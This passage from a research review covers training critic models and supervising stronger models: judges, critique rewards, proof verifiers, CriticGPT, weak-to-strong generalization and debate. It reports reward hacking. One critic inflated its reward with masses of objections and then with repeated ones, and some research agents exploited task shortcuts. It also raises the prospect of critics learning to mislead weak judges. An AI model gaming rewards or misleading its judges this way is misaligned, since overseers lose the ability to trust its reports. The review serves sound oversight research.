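Yu and colleagues repeated the training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six different judges. They measured each judge on RewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two answers.

| Judge during training | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench | Trained critic's utility |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 86.1% | 84.3 |
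| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM, a small reward model | 54.2% | 77.5 |

(The paper prints 83.9 for Skywork, but the scores it gives for the five tasks average 81.5.)

A judge that was right 70% of the time trained nearly as good a critic as one that was right 90% of the time. Some simple algebra suggests why. Suppose the judge is right with probability q on every comparison, its errors are random, and there are no ties. A critique whose true utility is u then receives an average score of

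(1 − q) + (2q − 1)u

The expected score rises with true utility u whenever the judge's accuracy q is above one half, so better critiques still get higher scores on average, but the judge's errors shrink the differences. A gap of 0.3 in true utility becomes 0.12 with a judge that is right 70% of the time, and 0.025 with PairRM. The average of ten independent judgements varies by roughly 0.16 by chance, so a critic trained with PairRM as the judge gets a very weak signal.

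Random errors in the judge therefore only slow the critic's learning, while a systematic preference limits how good the critic can become. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, for example, further comparisons only train the critic more strongly to ask for more text.

The fifth row of the table is the most relevant to whether a critic can surpass its judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.8 as a critic before training and 82.6 after training on its own judgements of the revisions, so it became a better critic than the untrained model that supplied those judgements. This is possible because the judge only had to compare two finished answers, which is easier than finding a fault and explaining how to repair it. However, GPT-4 judged the test, and models often have similar preferences, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that Llama shares with GPT-4 rather than better critiques.

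With Qwen as the judge, RCO raised the same critic's accuracy at picking the better answer on RewardBench from 69.7% to 77.6%, still well below Qwen's 86.1%. This is the only skill for which both models have a score. Yu and colleagues did not test how well Qwen writes critiques.

### The critique, the revision or the whole exchange

Rewarding only the revision can also go wrong, because a capable generator may improve its answer while ignoring a useless critique, which then gets the credit. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards on creative writing and research reports. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen3-8B, and the judge throughout was gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

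For the critique-only reward, the judge scored the critique on six criteria, such as specificity and faithfulness to the answer, without seeing the revision. For the revision-only reward, it decided whether the new answer was better than the old one, without seeing the critique. For the third reward, which Kim and colleagues call TAIScore, it read the request, answer, critique and revision together and gave a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

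Two critiques of a martial-arts story show why they wanted all of this in one mark. A 32B model proposed a coordinated redesign of the story's symbols, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. An 8B model asked for a few local changes, such as adding a former rival. The judge rated the 32B model's critique higher, 9.00 to 8.33. But the 8B generator could carry out only scattered pieces of it, and the judge gave the revision 3.50 for how well it followed the critique, compared with 8.75 for the revision based on the simpler critique.

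The table shows scores on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with its own automatic grader. The same untrained 8B generator wrote all the revisions.

| What the generator received | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original answer, unrevised) | 72.33 |
| A request to revise, with no critique | 73.30 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of some other answer | 72.88 |
| A critique by gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 |
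| Critic rewarded for the critique alone | 74.23 |
| Critic rewarded for the revision alone | 74.44 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 |

All three trained critics were more useful than gpt-oss-120B, the model that had judged them. The judge was fifteen times their size, so this is good evidence that a critic can become better than its judge at writing critiques for a particular generator. It is weaker evidence about skill at finding faults in general, because the critics were trained with this generator and gpt-oss-120B was not. Kim and colleagues also left the untrained 8B critic out of the comparison, and it may already have been nearly as useful as gpt-oss-120B. In an earlier trial with untrained models, replacing an 8B critic with one of 32B or 70B raised the quality of the revisions by only 0.02 to 0.15 points out of 10. Giving the same critique to a larger generator raised quality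 by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

Several checks address the worry that the critic had merely learned what the judge scores highly. Shuffling the critiques among the answers preserved the trained critic's style and confidence but gave worse results than no critique at all, so the benefit came from each critique's comments on the answer it was written for. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, rescored 800 exchanges and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs where neither model gave a tie, compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of these checks held the length of the revised answers constant, so the judge may still have scored longer ones higher.

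Kim and colleagues then also trained the generator to write first drafts more like the revisions that a judge preferred to the original answers. With a fixed critic trained on TAIScore, the generator reached 75.96 on WritingBench without any critique at test time. When they alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds, it reached 76.72. They say alternating helps because a better generator makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice, so the critic has to adapt.

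Three human annotators, deciding by majority, confirmed the main comparisons on 50 writing tasks. They preferred the generator trained with the TAIScore critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques in 35 cases, and the reverse in seven. They preferred the version trained in alternating rounds to the version with a fixed critic in 36 cases, and the reverse in five. The annotators judged the final answers and were not asked whether the critiques were true.

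### Human critiques as an answer key

Many critics compare two answers, critique them and give a verdict on which is better. Developers can check the verdict against a human preference, but with only two possible verdicts, a critic will often be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

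A model could judge the critique too, but it may not be able to tell on its own whether the critique is right. It can often do better by checking whether the critique makes the same points as a good one. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked models whether each was correct. GPT-5 mini agreed with the hand labels 49% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 86% for GPT-5 mini and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, but GPT-5 mini's improvement is far too large to be chance.

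Their reward builds on this comparison. The critic gets 0 for a wrong verdict. For a right one it gets

R = 1 + λA

where A is 1 if the overlap between its main points and the human ones, measured as an F1 score, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is at most 1. The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a public collection that supplied only part of the 164,000 training pairs. For the other pairs, an auxiliary model learned to predict the reward, and the researchers kept updating it as the critic's writing changed. Leaving those pairs with a reward for the verdict alone made the critic worse than if no pair had used the human critiques.

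Adding the reward for critiques modestly raised the average accuracy of a 7B critic's verdicts on seven tests, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Wang and colleagues print 64.8%, but their seven scores average 63.4%.) The wording of the critiques changed more. Critics rewarded only for verdicts relied on general words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while those also rewarded for matching people's points more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable". The new critiques also helped more in repairing programs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to revise answers to HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests, 87.2% of the answers passed, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from the critic rewarded for verdicts alone.

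Wang and colleagues also saw their critic learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments the reward was recall, the share of the human points that the critique covered, so the critic learned to produce a huge number of objections. Using F1 instead made that strategy less rewarding. But in long training runs the critic began repeating the same objection. Its critiques grew very long and its reward rose, while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then had to instruct the judge to check for repetition before scoring.

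### Turning 12,000 human critiques into key points

An overlap score rates a critique without showing what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more out of each human critique. They used 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with human critiques, again from HelpSteer3. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, broke each human critique into key points that a good critique of those two answers should cover. They then trained two helper models on these examples, both built on the same base model as the critic. One writes key points for a new pair of answers. The other, the verifier, checks a critique against those points and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect.

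If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had also omitted the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so the formula discourages guessing. But the formula counts only the key points, so an invented fault unrelated to them doesn't lower the score. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the critic earns this score only if its verdict is right.

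The key points have two other uses. When every attempt in a group fails, the critic would normally learn nothing. Li and colleagues therefore show it which key points one attempt missed and let it rewrite that attempt, without telling it which answer is better. If the new verdict is right, the rewrite joins the group so that the other attempts can be compared with it. The key points also extend the human critiques to the other 48,000 pairs, where the helper that writes key points is rewarded when critiques with right verdicts score higher under its points than critiques with wrong ones.

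| Training | 4B critic, average accuracy on seven tests | 12B critic, average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' reward | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In these tests, Wang and colleagues' reward barely improved on a reward for verdicts alone, while EnGRICH improved on it by about three points. Without the key-point score, 25.8% of the 12B critic's right verdicts rested on an unreliable critique, compared with 17.1% for the full method. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. Results also improved at each step as Li and colleagues raised the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The critiques were about as long as those of the competing methods, which suggests that the critic was not covering more points just by writing more.

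Neither team showed that its critic had surpassed its judge, because neither tested the judge (GPT-5 mini for Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max for the key points) as a critic on the same questions. Both methods are limited partly by these models and partly by the annotators. If the critic finds a real fault that the annotators overlooked, it earns no credit for it when its critique is compared with the human one.

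### Proofs and invented faults

A written proof can fail at any step and often has no final answer to check against a key. To train a critic for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek researchers first collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The critic, which they call a verifier, summarizes the faults it finds and then gives its own score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score.

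Under this reward, a critic can earn full marks by giving a bad proof the 0 it deserves because of a fault that isn't there. *ProofVerifier* (2026) nevertheless uses a reward of this kind, based only on whether the final verdict is right. The DeepSeek researchers instead had experts score the critic's analyses as well, and trained a second model on those scores. This meta-verifier reads a critique and decides whether the faults it names exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward is a product:

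R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. A correct score based on an invented fault now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects the invention. A critic that finds no fault in a bad proof also loses reward, because it will give the proof too high a score. But once the critic has found one fatal error, missing the rest doesn't lower its reward.

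The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that rated the analyses had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from critiques that get higher ratings from it without being more accurate. The unchanged accuracy of the proof scores at least shows that the critic did not get worse at judging proofs as its ratings rose.

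Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later compared their judge with experts directly. For *AdvancedMathBench*, a set of university-level proof problems, they collected about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs written by models. The experts marked which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair. The researchers then trained a 35B critic with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and gave the judge the expert's analysis. With that analysis, the judge agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. When it checked proofs unaided, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones, and only 32.0% for reasons that matched the experts'.

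The trained critic checked proofs far better than its judge, gpt-oss-120b, did unaided. Kong and colleagues average accuracy on valid and invalid proofs in the same way as the error-location F1. Their critic scored 82.1 on proofs held out from training, well above GPT-5.5. On the project's public test of proof checking, gpt-oss-120b scored 55.0, the same as the 35B model before training. The 82.1 and the 55.0 come from different sets of proofs. The critic also read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it judged the proof valid every time. And it had trained on proofs of the benchmark's own problems, so it might do less well on new problems. But the critic would still be ahead even if correcting for these differences removed much of the 27-point gap.

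This critic could surpass its judge because the experts' notes, not the judge's own mathematics, determined what was right. However, other models supplied some of the training labels. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which might have taught the critic to reject everything, so Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs as sound examples. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and others had to approve these repairs first.

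### Replacing the experts

Expert labels become more expensive as the generator improves, because its remaining errors are harder to find. The DeepSeek researchers noticed that their mathematicians worked faster when they started from a list of faults the critic suggested. The meta-verifier checks such suggestions, so the researchers automated the whole procedure.

To label a new proof, the critic writes n separate analyses. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault is confirmed in this way, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced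 human ones. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

This procedure can correct errors that a majority vote would make permanent. Suppose the critic notices a subtle gap in only one reading out of ten. A majority vote would approve the proof nearly every time, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent readings will report the gap, and the meta-verifier can then confirm it. Training on the resulting label teaches the critic to notice such gaps in a single reading. If the critic noticed the gap in only one reading out of a hundred, 64 readings would find it about 47% of the time.

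Analyzing a proof repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely, which is why the threshold k matters. If one in ten analyses of a sound proof reports a nonexistent fault, and the meta-verifier wrongly confirms 6% of those, then 64 independent analyses have a 32% chance of producing at least one confirmed false alarm, but only about a 6% chance of producing two or more.

Contest results provide an outside check because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The finished model both writes and criticises proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all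 64 of the model's own analyses, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its attempt. These results suggest that its criticism was reliable on contest problems, although they measure how well the model writes and checks proofs together.

They don't rule out errors that the critic and the meta-verifier share. MultiCritique and SCRIT have the same weakness. A proof with such an error enters the training data with a perfect score, and the next version of the critic learns to approve the same mistake. An expert would have caught it in the early rounds of training, but the last two rounds had no expert.

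## Supervising a model stronger than the source of the critiques

The mathematicians who scored proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 could follow them, so they could have corrected the critic at any point. As models improve, people will more often have to supervise work that they couldn't have produced and can't fully check. Critiques would still help if a critic can find faults in the work of a model stronger than itself, or if people can train a critic to find faults that they would miss.

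### Stronger models criticise better and are harder to criticise

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models, each more capable than the last, to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries, using example critiques written by people. Fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries had no faults that people could find, compared with more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even among summaries with known faults, those by stronger models were harder for any given critic to criticise. A fixed critic therefore becomes less useful as the model it criticises improves.

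A critic that improves along with the generator did better. Stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than weaker models did of theirs. Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this everywhere, and the trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words.

The researchers also tested whether a model can explain the faults it detects. Each model wrote two summaries of the same text. In one test, the model chose the summary it estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the summary with the less serious fault was chosen. The model's own estimates picked better summaries than its critiques did, by about the same margin at every model size. So models of every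 size seemed to detect some faults that they could not explain.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may also come from a model recognising the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tend to be flawed, without having noticed any flaw. The difference was reversed on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where using critiques to pick answers gave better results than using the estimates.

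The critiques were still useful to people. Some writers deliberately hid a flaw in a summary and recorded what it was. Other people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could also read up to eight critiques by the strongest model. The record let Saunders and colleagues check whether people had found a real flaw. People also reported about 50% more faults with help, but they might have been accepting false ones. The writers of the misleading summaries checked for this and judged 71% of the reported faults valid with help, compared with 73% without.

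### Weak-to-strong generalization

A year later, another OpenAI team studied weak supervision without involving people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

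PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the comparison model 90, the PGR is 0.5.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language-understanding questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter, which Burns and colleagues raised to nearly 80% by changing the loss to also reinforce the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, the task closest to criticism.

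These results are consistent with the ceiling argument, because training stopped before the students had copied their supervisors perfectly. When the supervisor was much weaker, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once, much as it did for the household-task students of Zhong and colleagues. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

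The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share an error on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy a smaller model's. They also point out that their large models had read a great deal of human-level work in pretraining, whereas no examples exist of work beyond human ability.

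Later theory explains where the gains come from. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for simple models that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and take the hard ones from its own pretraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and to overfitting to its labels. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), training on weak labels still falls short of training on correct ones, and the main difficulty is working out which weak labels are correct. Confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the test items differ from the training items.

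Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for closing the gap, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. One method used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak model judge answers. None of the four methods recovered more than 23% of the gap on human preferences between chat answers.

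The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed and tested methods for 800 hours in total and recovered 0.97 of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A method the agents had found improved Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, by half a point, which is within the noise.

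The PGR of 0.97 also depended on the correct labels. The agents never saw them, but they could submit predictions any number of times and receive a PGR computed from those labels. The labels therefore guided the search for a method, even though no model trained on them. Some agents also exploited shortcuts in the tasks. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries, which they could recognise because they understood the tasks.

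### CriticGPT: people hide the bug, then grade the critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people supervise CriticGPT, a model that reviews code and is often better at it than they are. CriticGPT and its main comparison, a version of ChatGPT, started from the same GPT-4 model.

For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also tested an existing critic on the bug three times, and made the bug harder to spot if the critic caught it every time. This check helped avoid the simple, repetitive errors that had spoiled SCRIT's trial with model-inserted errors.

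The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial complaints, or invented problems, and on how good it was overall. A reward model was trained to predict the overall rankings, and the critic was then trained with reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.

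At test time, CriticGPT also searches among its own critiques. It writes 28 for each program and keeps the one with the highest value of

score from the reward model + λ × number of passages criticised

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints, so λ sets the balance between the two.

In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flags that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". The critique also overstates several lesser issues, such as the program opening files only for reading.

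### How CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They add that better reviewers surely exist.

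CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Human reviewers who were given its critique as a first draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the joint critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time.

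People could train a critic that finds more bugs than they do because they didn't have to find the bugs themselves. A contractor who inserted a bug into a program only has to check whether a critique mentions it, while someone reading the program for the first time would have to find the bug before they could tell that a critique had missed it. Training can therefore reward a critique for catching a bug that most contractors would overlook. Knowing about the inserted bug doesn't help the contractor check the critique's other claims, which may be one reason invented problems remained common.

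Two results support this explanation. Contractors agreed much more on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than people to judge this.

### Errors that nobody planted

Inserted bugs are more severe than the natural ones in the test and harder for people to spot, but they are of different kinds. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. A person had already caught every natural bug in the test, so neither set contains the errors that matter most for supervising a stronger model, which are those that a model makes naturally and people overlook.

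McAleese and colleagues came closer to such errors in another experiment, which ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers. Still, the critic evidently directed people to real errors that the first reviewer had missed, in subjects outside its training.

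In the hardest test, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult contest problems many times, until they had pairs of programs in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the program that passed, without running either. Critiques from an early critic the size of GPT-4 did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the setup favored ChatGPT, which had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had only one at each program. But a supervisor could easily face the same imbalance in practice.

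CriticGPT's training needs no tests or reference solutions, so the method can be used on work that has neither, if someone can plant a realistic fault. People can plant a bug in a program they barely understand by changing a sign, but they would find it much harder to plant a flaw in the design of a large system, where the flaw may be in how distant parts fit together. McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines.

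### A small critic that only suggests a direction

A critic can be useful without outperforming the generator at the task. CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o with contest problems, and DeepCritic's 7B critic helped a 72B generator, but both critics had trained on rewards from tests or labels. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* starts with ordinary small models. The small model reads a larger model's answer and suggests a direction for revision, such as checking a condition or filling a gap in the reasoning, and the larger model revises its answer.

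In the main experiment, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiques Phi-4 (14 billion). The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of several final answers was right. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| What Phi-4 received before revising | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 4 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
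|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique and no revision | 50.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| A critique of each answer | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| The best critique, for all answers | 51.5 | 80.3 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| A random critique, for all answers | 52.0 | 72.2 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| The worst critique, for all answers | 51.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

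The researchers defined the best critique as one after which a wrong answer became right, and the worst as one after which a right answer became wrong. For each question, they chose the best critique from the critiques of all the attempts and gave it to Phi-4 with each of its answers to that question.

On GPQA with four attempts, the worst critiques lowered the score from 74.8 to 68.2, and even random ones lowered it slightly. The benefit of ordinary critiques is less certain. With a single attempt, they added about three correct answers out of 198. The larger gain with 16 attempts is hard to interpret because 16 random guesses among four options would include the right one 99% of the time. Critiques that merely made Phi-4 change its answer more often would also have raised this score.

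On IFEval, critiques raised the score by more than ten points with a single attempt. But with 4 or 16 attempts, even the worst critiques led to much better results than no revision. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from giving Phi-4 the instructions a second time, whatever the critique contains. The researchers did not check this by asking Phi-4 to revise without a critique. In another test, with models that reason at length, critiques by Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's first-attempt accuracy on 60 competition problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

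The researchers also trained the larger model to do without the critic. The larger model answered each question several times, and the small model criticised each answer. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as advice. The larger model then learned by on-policy self-distillation from a copy of itself that saw the critique.

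This raised Phi-4's average score on IFEval from 61.6 to 68.7. On 121 held-out science questions, a 4B model with a 1.7B critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training. Its score fell to 39.3% after ten rounds, so the six-round result probably overstates the gain.

The first check uses the answer key and is the main protection against misleading critiques. The paper presents the method as suited to tasks without reliable labels, but without the key only the relevance check would remain, and a relevant critique can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers did not train on critiques filtered for relevance alone. They also did not give the larger model its own critiques filtered by both checks, so most of the training benefit may have come from selecting correct revisions.

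### Opera: expertise passed on through corrections

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies the opposite arrangement, a critic stronger than the model it criticises. The critic intervenes while a coding agent is working. It reviews the work at regular intervals and whenever something suggests trouble, such as a repeated command or a claim to have finished.

When the critic finds a problem, it writes a note that cites the evidence, proposes the smallest correction and states how to tell when the problem is gone. The critic then audits the note in a separate step and rejects it if the evidence is weak. An accepted note stays open until the evidence meets the note's original criterion, because an agent can follow the advice without fixing the problem.

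Mei and colleagues used these interventions to teach a weaker model. Qwen3.5-9B attempted programming tasks while Qwen3.8-27B criticised it, and they fine-tuned the 9B model on its own successful attempts. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the 27B model's successful attempts at the same 67 tasks. They tested both copies without a critic.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-Bench Pro, unfamiliar projects | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
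|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The 27B model's own attempts | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| The 9B model's attempts, guided by the 27B critic | 38.9% | 25.8% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, where the tasks are changes to real software projects, training the student on its own criticised attempts worked as well as training it to copy the stronger model. On Terminal-Bench, which has a different task format and gives the agent different tools, copying the stronger model greatly reduced the student's performance, but training on criticised attempts did not reduce it. Mei and colleagues explain that the criticised attempts consist of the student's own actions, so training on them changes its habits less. These attempts also contain the student's typical mistakes followed by corrections, which the stronger model's attempts rarely do. The study covers only one student and one benchmark outside the training format.

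The student did not come close to surpassing its critic. The 27B model solved about 75% of a different sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks without help. The software tests served as the answer key in this experiment because they determined which attempts entered the training data. Without them, the student would also have learned from attempts in which it followed bad advice or stopped too early.

Opera needs no answer key when it only assists an agent, though the critic reads the results of commands the agent ran. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 65.9% to 73.8% on Terminal-Bench and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. When Mei and colleagues removed the audits, the gains shrank from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. So a model's check of its own critiques can help a lot even when nobody supplies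 the right answer.

The critic did not have to be stronger than the agent, either. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points from criticising their own work, although self-criticism used extra computation that Mei and colleagues did not give the baseline. The weak Qwen3.5-9B solved no DeepSWE task with any critic. On the two benchmarks where it solved any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT's.

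### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In the work described so far, the critique goes to the generator or to a human reviewer. It could also go to a weak model that decides whether to reward a stronger model's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using contest programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule and draw the resulting grid.

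A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of the model acts as the critic and may agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's answer and argument. The table shows how much the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, changes when a critic takes part.

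| Strong model and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Change in judge's F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

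The last two changes could easily be chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. The benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing.

A large difference in ability between the two models did not guarantee a benefit. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate was 13 points higher than its judge's, but it did not help the judge. Qwen3.5-122B did help its judge, with a lead of less than 9 points. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the two pairs without a benefit, it was no better.

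The judges in those two pairs also checked less once they had a critique to read. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after reading only the proposer's argument, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability. The first condition might also explain why the early OpenAI critic failed to help contractors with contest programs, if the critic was no better than the contractors at recognising the program that passed.

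In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judges did check the critiques, but they were about as accurate as they would have been if they had simply accepted the critic's verdicts. Accepting those verdicts is safe only if the critic is honest. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win arguments, so we can't tell from their results how these judges would cope with a critic that had learned to mislead them.

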